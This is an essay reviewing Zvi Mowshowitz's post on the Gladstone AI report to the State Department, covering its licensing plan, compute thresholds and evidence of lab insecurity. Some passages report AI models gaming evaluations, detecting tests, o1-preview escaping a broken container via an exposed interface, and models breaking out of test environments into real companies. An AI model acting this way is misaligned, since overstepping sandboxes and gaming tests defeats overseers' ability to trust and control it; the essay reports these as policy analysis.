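# Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2024 review of the Gladstone AI report to the US State Department

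## The report, its press coverage and the post

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) is a long blog post reviewing a plan for US government action against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Gladstone AI, a company of four people, wrote the plan with State Department funding and released it on 11 March 2024. The review appeared ten days later on LessWrong, a forum for debate among people worried about AI.

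Fortune (2024) describes Mowshowitz as a former startup founder who writes frequently about AI safety. He publishes a weekly post that goes through the AI news item by item, and he covers subjects that are too big for it in separate posts. For this reason he cut the Gladstone report out of *AI #55*, which was still one of his longest weekly posts. Several of the report's first critics thought the fears in it were silly. Mowshowitz shares those fears, and his complaints are about the quality of the evidence and the strictness of the proposed rules.

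### How the State Department came to ask

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. VentureBeat dates the founding to 2022, but *Avoiding extinction*, GZERO's interview with Jeremie Harris, dates it to 2021. The brothers had earlier run an AI company that went through the startup incubator Y Combinator. They left it after OpenAI's 2020 release of the language model GPT-3 convinced them that models would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger. They then began briefing officials.

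Billy Perrigo reports in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but told the Harris brothers that another department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of dangers it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000. Some accounts date the commission to October and others to November, probably because the contract followed the tender. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so the bureau had asked about AI's dangers before most of the public had any reason to. The State Department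 did not tell TIME what it decided about the list.

The work took thirteen months. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall (2024) report in *Defense in Depth* that they spoke with more than two hundred people: officials of the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team also sought out sceptics of AI risk and held workshops where government weapons experts attacked its draft analysis and recommendations.

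Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024. The first page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. By the time the report was published, Beall had left the company to start a super PAC (a political fundraising committee), which he launched the same day. A VentureBeat reporter found the timing strange. Jeremie Harris replied that Beall ran the committee independently and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

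### Compute, weights and licences

The plan depends on three ideas that a newcomer needs before its proposals make sense.

An AI model of this kind is a large file of numbers, which are arbitrary before training. During training, computers feed the model examples and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its outputs, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Mowshowitz uses an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the report came out.

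Regulators like to target compute because it is hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that frontier training needs huge amounts of it, that the data centres supplying it are large physical objects, and that a government can withhold chips but not algorithms, which anyone can copy. But a model's danger lies in what it can do, and the compute used to train it doesn't measure that directly. The Gladstone report concedes that as algorithms improve, the same abilities will need less compute, and that controls on compute might eventually stop working.

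A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has them can run the model and modify it, including by removing its safety training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Publication is irreversible, and if a published model later turns out to be dangerous, Edouard Harris told TIME, "all you can do is just take the damage." Theft of the weights has much the same effect.

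US policy in early 2024 set compute thresholds above which extra monitoring and other requirements applied, but developers didn't need anyone's approval to begin training. Under licensing, a developer must apply before training and show that it meets certain conditions (protecting the weights from theft would be an obvious one), and the regulator may refuse. The regulator uses compute to determine who has to apply.

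### The five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues divide their plan into five "lines of effort", in this order:

1. The executive branch sets up interim safeguards within one to three years. It creates an AI Observatory to follow developments, imposes a first set of "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards on developers of advanced AI, forms a task force to oversee them, and tightens controls on the supply chain, including exports.
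2. The government prepares for incidents. Agencies form working groups, train their staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans.
3. The government pays for technical safety research, including research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), and develops safety and security standards.
4. Congress, on a horizon of four years or more, puts the safeguards into law. It creates a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), and a regime of criminal and civil liability, with emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.
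5. The United States takes the system abroad, through international law, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and joint control of the supply chain with allies.

The first line of effort sets interim rules to gain time for the second and third, the fourth makes those rules permanent, and the fifth extends them to other countries. The title, "Defense in Depth", refers to stacking several controls so that no single failure is fatal. "Defense in Depth" also says that some of its recommendations may be flawed and need vetting by specialists, but this admission got little attention in the press coverage.

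### What the press made of it

TIME had the report before publication and ran two articles on 11 March. In the main one, Perrigo opened with the worst case, an "extinction-level threat to the human species", and then listed the boldest measures. The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. A new agency would choose the limit, and could, for example, set it just above the amount used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Above a lower threshold, frontier companies would need permission to train and deploy new models. The report also said the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty.

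Perrigo asked Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about the training ban, and Allen thought it "extremely unlikely" that the government would adopt it. The State Department did not respond to requests for comment on the report. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* covered worries that lab staff had shared anonymously.

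CNN followed that week with Matt Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, praised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. As Egan reports them, neither response mentioned a training limit or any of the report's other recommendations.

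VentureBeat quoted a social media comment by William Falcon, head of the open-source company Lightning AI, who thought TIME had reported that open-source AI will cause an extinction-level event and called the claim "very silly". TIME had instead reported a warning that advanced AI in general could, in the worst case, cause extinction. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg (2024) interviewed David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for TheStreet. Bader gave a calmer assessment, seeing plenty of hype and also "a lot of real-world threats".

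The executive summary presents a milder plan than the one TIME's readers saw. In its thirteen pages, Harris and colleagues propose an agency with "rulemaking and licensing powers" and a liability regime that is partly criminal. They don't mention a compute threshold above which training becomes a crime, a ban on publishing weights, or prison terms. They mention open models as a reason AI technology spreads so easily, and human extinction in a footnote defining "catastrophic risks". This restraint may not have been their own choice. In 2025, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction", and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that outperforms people in every area).

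The two versions don't contradict each other. An agency that licenses training can refuse every application above some level, and criminal liability can mean prison. But only the full plan gives the specifics: the ceiling on training, the penalties for publishing weights, the numerical thresholds, the tying of chip export licences to monitoring hardware on the chips, and a possible block on publishing research that makes algorithms more efficient. TIME selected the most alarming details available but reported them accurately, and Perrigo kept the plan's qualifications ("possibly", "as an example"). Mowshowitz later read the full text and confirmed Perrigo's account of the ceiling and the criminal penalties.

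### How Mowshowitz worked through it

The coverage shaped Mowshowitz's post, and the order in which he obtained his sources is still visible in it. He opens with Edouard Harris's Twitter summary of the findings and directs readers to TIME's article on the lab employees, which he calls good. When he turns to remedies, he at first has only the five lines of effort to go on. He writes that they all seem fine "if implemented well" but "sidestep the actually hard questions". The one concrete rule he could find was on chip exports, where almost everyone already agreed in principle.

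The detailed proposals were in a document that readers had to request from Gladstone. Mowshowitz requested it as a member of the media and meanwhile relied on TIME for the specifics. These convinced him that the proposals were serious. He called them "exactly the standard compute limit regime", with approval required above one threshold and training banned above a second. He was unimpressed by an expert's prediction that the US government would never agree. He supposed that a year or two earlier the same expert would have called even a reporting threshold very unlikely, and the government had since adopted one. This is a fair point about forecasting, but going from reporting training runs to banning them is a much bigger step than introducing reporting was.

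He then presents two reactions. The first sceptical response he came across was dismissive, and he passes it on with little comment. The other comes from Ben Brooks, who "actually reads the damn thing". Brooks was unlikely to support the plan. He had led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, and he later made the case for open models in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (Brooks, 2025). Mowshowitz still credits him for engaging with the plan's tiers and numbers.

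Mowshowitz then goes through the full document more or less section by section, but out of order. He starts with the permanent licensing regime (the fourth line of effort), then covers the international proposals, and then the interim safeguards, preparedness and research. He explains that he described the permanent regime first because the interim safeguards are meant to be mostly the same system.

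Mowshowitz gives the document's length as 284 pages, or 161 without the acknowledgements, references and appendices. TIME gives 247. The figures probably describe two versions, since TIME's is for the document the State Department received on 26 February and Mowshowitz was counting the copy he read after publication. Krietzberg, also writing after publication, gives "nearly 300". No one involved seems to have explained the difference.

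Mowshowitz treats the document as two reports, one describing the danger and one proposing what to do. He mostly agrees with the first, but he mostly agreed before reading it, and he thinks it fails with the readers who matter most, sceptics who already know the arguments. He grants that a government-backed report may make the worry easier for newcomers to take seriously. He likes the general structure of the second and praises it for being concrete and detailed, but he finds its compute thresholds far too low. The report's side later replied that the numbers were only illustrations. He advises getting agreement on the structure while continuing to work on "talking price", by which he means negotiating the thresholds.

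## The evidence of danger and whether it persuades

Almost everything new in Gladstone's account of the danger came from employees of the frontier labs, many of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. Mowshowitz reads the rest as restating arguments already familiar to anyone following the debate. Whether the report gives a sceptic reason to reconsider therefore depends on what the employees said and how far a reader can trust the sample.

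### What the lab employees said

TIME printed several of the accounts. One person described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that didn't want to slow its work. Another worried that their lab had no adequate way to contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought their labs could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their models. Gladstone judged that such attempts would probably succeed, "if they have not already".

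In a Twitter thread that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Edouard Harris describes a running joke inside one lab that its security was so bad it was doing more for the AI capabilities of America's adversaries than the adversaries were. Egan reports that one employee thought releasing a particular next-generation model openly would be "horribly bad", because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy".

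Mowshowitz believes most of this. He thinks the joke is probably true, and says he knows from other sources that many lab staff share these concerns. But he objects to the evidence. Gladstone's passage on loss of control gives three accounts, and the team spoke to about two hundred people, so a sceptic can fairly assume that these are the biggest worries of the three most worried people it met. If only one interviewee in fifty held alarming views, two hundred interviews would still turn up four such people. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the people Gladstone asked thought their own lab was unprepared.

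The sample probably does lean toward worried people, as Mowshowitz suspects. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe. But two hundred is the wrong denominator, because it includes the officials and outside experts whom Gladstone consulted. The summary by Harris and colleagues doesn't say how many interviewees worked at a lab. If forty did, three would be about one in thirteen of them.

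The count also matters less for some accounts than for others. In one, a major lab tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls, and without understanding well what they could do. Whether that happened doesn't depend on what the other interviewees thought. Mowshowitz calls the practice terrible, while granting that the risk at the time was arguably minimal, "although it looks that way right until it isn't". The account is uncorroborated, and anonymity makes corroboration hard to get.

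By 2026 lab employees were voicing such fears under their own names. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two colleagues who stayed supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that employees' concern increases with seniority. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

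This largely removes the suspicion that Gladstone had found three cranks, but it still isn't the statistic Mowshowitz asked for, because a letter only shows the opinions of those who signed it. The nearest thing to a proper survey is a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI. Those were researchers in general, though, and the question wasn't about their employers' precautions.

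### A 4% to 20% chance of what?

Gladstone's most striking figures come from a December 2023 poll of "a handful" of frontier researchers, who put the chance of an AI disaster in the coming year at between 4% and 20%. Egan notes that Gladstone itself called these estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias.

One problem is that accounts differ on what the researchers were estimating. In Egan's account, it was the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. In Edouard Harris's thread, it was the chance that the world would end up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" that year, and a path can begin long before anyone notices it. Mowshowitz found the first wording strange. He noted that elections have global and irreversible effects, and asked whether it would count if an AI campaign swung the race for the White House, and in which direction.

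He also warns against reading "catastrophic" as "existential". He would have considered a 4% to 20% chance of an existential disaster in 2024 alone crazy. But Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, and on that definition his own estimate is near the bottom of the range. He would not have offered 26-to-1 odds against such an event, which imply a chance of just under 4%.

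The year ended without a catastrophe of that kind, but this is only weak evidence that the researchers were wrong. If the true chance was 20%, a quiet year was still four times as likely as a catastrophe, and if it was 4%, a quiet year was nearly certain. Someone who began 2024 evenly split between "20%" and "practically zero" should have ended it about 44% confident in the first and 56% in the second. Five quiet years in a row would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that at a constant 20% is about one in three. Under the "path" wording, a quiet year is almost no evidence.

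Edouard Harris had made a similar point to TIME before most of 2024 had passed. He said frontier researchers saw their work as something like Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is a poor reason to pull it again. One bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk, which is within the poll's range. The poll's main weakness is that only a handful of people answered a vague question, which no outcome in 2024 could have changed.

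### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The security claims are easier to check, at least in principle. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, a companion to the action plan, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) had already written that the labs largely lacked the defences to stop a nation state from taking their models. Mowshowitz agreed that security was woefully inadequate, but wondered why no stolen weights had surfaced if they were so easy to steal. Meta's first Llama weights had leaked in 2023, but he knew of no theft from a frontier lab, and he thought it very unlikely that every thief had the discipline to keep quiet. Though he still found this "super weird", he guessed that no one had yet made a serious attempt, perhaps because a spy agency with someone inside a lab would rather wait for a more valuable model.

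Gladstone had come across similar reasoning inside a lab. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The Harris brothers were baffled that anyone expected spies to reveal what they had stolen. They have a point about states, which can study a stolen model in private. But criminals would want to sell it, so the fact that no copy has appeared does count against theft by them.

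A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) explicitly reported lab insiders' claim that nation states had been regularly stealing the weights of leading models, which Mowshowitz had seen no report of. But the public cases it cites involve other things, such as phishing emails to OpenAI staff and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets. In its most detailed account, a former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws, one that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and one that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers undetected. He said managers and security teams knew of both and left them open for months. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that the brothers learned of an attack on a top US company's AI data centre in which the attackers took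 intellectual property, but neither source confirms the theft of a named model.

Others agree that the defences were poor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired (allegedly for leaking) after he criticised its security in a memo, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the labs measured their security against "random tech startups". The policy research institute RAND concluded that if AI advances quickly, protecting weights will take far more investment than the labs are on course to make. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares the labs' security to Swiss cheese, but it relies on Gladstone's 2025 report, so it is hardly independent evidence. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It describes how researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, using Claude,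 broke into OpenAI during a security test and reached its private code.

The copying that outsiders can document is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. This requires access to the rival's product but not a break-in. Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee, citing the committee's earlier finding that the Chinese company DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models to build R1, and said that such attacks had since become more common and more sophisticated.

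No confirmed theft of frontier weights seems to have become public since Mowshowitz wrote, so his puzzle remains. But his solution looks weaker now, because it is hard to believe that no state has seriously tried, given how far one security firm got and how much more the weights are now worth.

### Tests that developers and models can game

Gladstone also warned regulators against relying on evaluations, the tests developers run to check a model for dangerous abilities. A developer who knows the questions in advance can fine-tune a model (retrain it slightly) to pass, and teaching the model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. TIME reports that an expert with "direct knowledge" of one unnamed lab judged that the lab was gaming evaluations in this way.

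Mowshowitz accepts the warning. He would keep evaluators separate from developers, keep changing the questions, and stop labs from controlling the choice of evaluator. He gives particular weight to Gladstone's further concern that a capable model may notice it is being tested and behave accordingly. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month, had already shown signs of this. He regards such behaviour as ordinary, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people who realise they are being tested and do what it takes to pass.

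Later events support this part of Gladstone's case better than its interviews did. Harris and Harris describe a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to recover a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment. A bug kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new container that printed the text.

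*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a larger incident. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out during internal testing. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that models from more than one developer had recently broken out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. A commenter on *lc's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, said that a month before the Hugging Face attack, the independent evaluator METR had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests at the highest rate METR had measured so far.

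These incidents also bear out the employee's doubts about their lab's containment. Mills (2026) reports in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious a typical one was. The accusation that a lab rigged its tests still rests on one anonymous expert, but there is now public evidence that models themselves can subvert tests.

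### Losing control when alignment succeeds

In Gladstone's account, alignment failure causes loss of control. A system acquires aims its makers didn't intend, becomes very capable, and escapes all their efforts to contain it. Mowshowitz thinks this is sound, if understated, but says it leaves out another way control could be lost.

Suppose that alignment works and every AI does what its owner wants. A company that lets its AI set prices and sign contracts without waiting for human approval will move faster than one that doesn't, and its rivals must follow or lose business. Competition also rewards owners who tell their AIs to gather money and influence. After enough rounds, humans no longer make the decisions that matter, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone, and any firm that took those decisions back would lose business. Some people would also let their AIs loose on purpose, for amusement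 or because they think AI deserves to be free.

This rests on the presumption that a less capable party will not keep control of a more capable and more persuasive one indefinitely, and that anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain why. Shareholders who direct managers with more knowledge of the business, and voters who dismiss governments full of experts, are partial counterexamples. But the people in these cases have broadly similar abilities, and courts enforce the arrangements. The presumption is a reasonable starting point, though it doesn't establish how likely a loss of control is.

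The omission is also narrower than it looks from Mowshowitz's post. Gladstone's 2023 survey has a section on "societal risks and loss of human agency", separate from its pages on alignment failure, so Gladstone knew of this kind of risk even if the action plan's central case left it out. The omission still matters because the plan would fund alignment research, which can't fix a problem that arises when alignment succeeds.

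The labs are under some of the pressure he describes. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the push to build more powerful systems increasingly led labs to hire people more interested in capabilities than in risks. Insiders told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race". These are examples of people who know the risks rushing and delegating work to AI, which falls short of losing control of it.

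### The objections Gladstone answers

Some opponents of regulation say that the labs can regulate themselves. Mowshowitz thinks this objection has been answered well, and adds that some developers, including Meta and Mistral, had already announced plans he considers irresponsible. The labs' incentives also support his view. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and because a company that spends heavily when its competitors don't falls behind.

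The record since 2024 has been similar. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The reviewers found that these three and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger levels. The panel included several prominent people already worried about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the method penalises open models, so the grades deserve somewhat less weight. The retreat from the pledges is easier to verify, because readers can check it against the companies' published policies. Labs do sometimes pause voluntarily. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents.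 But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

On competitiveness, Gladstone admits that its rules would slow some American AI work, but replies that they would leave most of it alone and that better security would help the United States by keeping its work from rivals. Mowshowitz agrees with the reasoning if the thresholds are high enough, but he thinks Gladstone's are too low. He adds that China restricts its own companies heavily and gets most of its AI abilities from the United States anyway. The security argument is weaker than he allows. It is strong if spies are stealing model weights, but securing the weights does not prevent distillation, the best-documented kind of copying. By 2025 Harris and Harris were warning that security rules could hinder American researchers, and that losing the race this way would be as bad as losing it to theft.

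Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. Gladstone answers that governments can and should deal with both. Mowshowitz replies more bluntly that the argument would count against doing almost anything, and that nobody can work for social justice if they are dead. These replies answer the objection in this form. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues instead that talk of imminent AGI makes the companies' plans seem inevitable and serves as their sales pitch to investors. Saying that people can care about two problems at once doesn't answer that charge. Still, a plan to license the companies and cap their training would be an odd way to attract investors. The charge fits Gladstone's 2025 report better, since it presents superintelligence as a prize that America must win.

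Gladstone names two AI researchers who see no serious danger, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and replies that many other mainstream researchers disagree. Mowshowitz says that citing one authority against another leaves the reader with "exactly nothing useful", and that nobody who had weighed the standard arguments and rejected them should change their mind on this basis. He thinks better of Gladstone's reply to people who expected AI progress to stall soon, which was that the labs' own engineers, who were best placed to know, did not expect a stall, and that their view justified targeted rules that would do little if the engineers turned out to be wrong. The engineers were right, and two years later the labs' models were breaking into other companies' systems without being asked to.

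### The objections it leaves out

Mowshowitz thinks the report leaves out the best arguments against regulation, above all that governments are terrible at it. Interest groups twist a careful draft, agencies apply it in ways nobody intended, and later changes make it worse. He replies that the realistic alternative must be compared with doing nothing, which he considers unacceptable here.

The comparison is the right one, but its result depends on how large the danger is, which he says the report fails to show a sceptic. His reply therefore works mainly for readers who already share his estimate. Bad regulation can also be worse than a weak version of good regulation, because a government can act forcefully on a misreading. By June 2026 the United States had banned exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos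 Export Ban*, the interviewer, Justin Hendrix, suggested that the case for the ban overstated research by Amazon, which, according to independent researchers, had stopped short of getting working attack code.

A related worry is regulatory capture. Licensing may hurt the big labs at first, but in time they will use it to their advantage. Mowshowitz says that proposals like this one avoid the problem because their designers had it in mind, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. He could have given a better reply, that rules covering only very large training runs leave small firms alone. In a study of how to govern AI security, RAND cautions that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

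He was still having this argument in 2026. In *AI #179 Part 2* he responds to critics of a new bill who asked what a regulator that wanted to kill open models could do with it, and to others who asked the same about a regulator that wanted to hurt a major lab. He calls these good questions, but insists that no bill can let people publish any model they like just because it is "open". He is right, but this means that any agency powerful enough to be useful could also abuse its power.

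The last objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, and that bad ones are hard to change. Mowshowitz replies that waiting is unsafe, because by the time anyone fully understands what is going wrong, it may be impossible to stop. He adds that the objection was stronger in 2023, before policymakers had identified chips, data centres and very large training runs as places to intervene. He also expects delay to lead to heavier regulation, because once capable models are widespread, a government could contain them only by policing every device that can run or at least fine-tune them.

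His point about chips and data centres proves less than he wants, because it shows where to intervene but not what to require there. A licence is only as good as the tests behind it, and developers and models can game those tests. The 2026 incidents offer evidence both for and against waiting. Hugging Face detected the attack and the labs investigated, so some failures do become visible while people can still respond, but a worse one might not. His argument about proliferation is the most persuasive, even for someone unsure of the danger, because publication can't be undone. But it supports controls on publishing weights much more directly than it supports a ceiling on training.

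## The compute thresholds and the dispute over them

Most of Mowshowitz's disagreement with Gladstone is about where to set the ceiling on training compute. He accepts sorting models by training compute and applying stricter rules to the larger ones, which he says "seems like the only way a sane system could operate". But he reads the plan as proposing to outlaw training runs the size of GPT-4's, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

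### The tiers and Mowshowitz's alternative

Gladstone's chart has four tiers. Tier 1 covers most AI work, which Gladstone wants to leave alone. Tier 2 starts at 10^23 FLOP and Tier 3 at 10^24. A smaller model also enters Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, though only developers of Tier 2 models have to run the test. Tier 4 starts at 10^25. Gladstone would ban training models that large because it thinks the risk of losing control of them is too high for now.

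| Tier | Starts at, in Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's lowest figure | Where he thinks it more likely to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^24 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 4 (training ceiling) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Gladstone's case for Tier 3 is that a leak of such a model's weights would be irreversible and could seriously harm national security. Mowshowitz agrees that a leak would be irreversible but doubts it would do that much harm. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is slightly below the middle of Gladstone's Tier 3, and he wouldn't have thought it a big deal if its weights had leaked the day he wrote, since he expected better models to be available for download within a year anyway. He can see a case for real risk from 10^25 upwards, but expects that regulators would in practice have to start at 10^26, because he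 sees no way to keep GPT-4-level models from becoming generally available. He raises Tier 2 to 10^24 mainly to adjust for his higher Tier 3 threshold.

He is blunter about the ceiling. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were already over 10^25, Claude 3 presumably was too, and Inflection-2 was barely over. He wouldn't promise 99.99% safety if their developers published the weights and left them out for years, but he thinks that much caution would require the world to give up too much. A ceiling below existing models would also force a bad choice between withdrawing them and giving their owners a permanent monopoly. He thought an argument about loss of control would at least be "non-crazy" for the next generation (GPT-5 and its rivals). He therefore considers 10^27 the lowest ceiling anyone could sanely propose, and thinks even 10^28 would be "quite the ask".

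| Model | Estimated training compute | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Tier 4 (banned) | Tier 3, or Tier 2 if Tier 3 starts at 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Tier 4 (banned) | Tier 3, or Tier 2 if Tier 3 starts at 10^26 |

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives the figure in the table. Four months after Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no practical path to holding back GPT-4-level models, anyone could download one trained with nearly twice GPT-4's compute.

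Compute is a crude way to sort models at the bottom of the scale too. The research group Epoch AI found that the first models to pass 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, systems for playing the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. The MMLU test seems meant to add a measure of ability, but 70% is a low bar. GPT-3.5 scored about that, as did dozens of modified versions of Meta's Llama 2, which nobody seriously regarded as weapons.

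The compute ceiling Mowshowitz wants to bargain over determines how soon the ban would affect leading models. Harris and colleagues wrote in their 2023 survey that the compute behind these models was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about twenty months. Raising the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^27 would therefore postpone the ban by a little over three years, and raising it to 10^28 would postpone it by about five.

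### How a breakout timeline gives a threshold

In the Gladstone report, Harris and colleagues weigh the costs and benefits of each threshold using a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model equal to the current best. Officials who write contingency plans decide how much warning they need, and the regulator uses that to calculate how much computing power it can leave unsupervised. In the plan's example, the target is 18 months to train a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions.

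This example illustrates the method but is not Gladstone's own calculation. It assumes that GPT-4's training compute was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so an actor who needs the full 18 months to do that much computation is running at 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip in early 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might get 40% of that. The actor would therefore need roughly 1,100 chips. Anyone with more could finish in less than the 18 months the planners allow, so the regulator would want to supervise them.

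To turn this into a threshold for a single training run, the regulator also has to assume how long runs last. In three months, 1,100 chips at 40% utilization perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which falls in the example's Tier 3.

This cluster is small. Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, some three hundred times as many. If the regulator makes the pessimistic assumption that a rival will find a way to train the same model with half the compute, it can leave only about 560 chips unsupervised.

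It is also unclear whether the method's target is the current best model or GPT-4 specifically. This didn't matter when Gladstone wrote, because GPT-4 was then about the best model. If the target is the current best, the threshold rises with the compute used to train that model. For a best model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same 18 months would allow about 27,000 H100s. But if GPT-4's abilities are dangerous in themselves, the target should stay at GPT-4, and the threshold has to fall as training methods improve. The two readings now give very different thresholds, so a regulator would have to decide whether it wants to protect a lead or guard against a particular ability.

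### The correction

Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied in the comments soon after the post appeared. He called the summary good and accurate overall but made one correction, saying that the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", included to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set. He added that Ben Brooks had also mistaken them for recommendations in most of his criticisms.

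His reason was that the field moves so fast that any concrete number might be out of date within months, which is also why the plan gives the new agency wide freedom to set its own numbers. He attached screenshots of several disclaimers and pointed out that TIME's article had correctly introduced the ceiling with the words "as an example". He thought more disclaimers would only have lengthened a document that Mowshowitz had already called long.

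Mowshowitz conceded at once and said he was sad that he had missed the warning, as everyone else he had read seemed to have done. But he argued that a warning has to appear everywhere a reader might come across the numbers alone, and that even this probably wouldn't work. He expected people to say that a figure was "technically not a proposal" and then treat it as one. He thought they would have a point, and that an author should give as examples the numbers he would choose if he had to choose today. He still thought his own numbers were about as low as anyone could realistically go without much stronger evidence of trouble.

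Harris is right about the text. Even the short executive summary describes "an example regulatory regime" and leaves it to regulators to set and update their own thresholds. But Mowshowitz is right about how people read it, and the best evidence is the TIME article Harris cited. Further down, the article treats the example as a proposal, describing monitoring hardware on chips as a way to enforce "proposed rules against training AI systems larger than GPT-4".

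Mowshowitz's complaint still has some force after the correction, because a regulator who adopts the method may well set a ceiling close to the 10^25 its designers got when they applied it.

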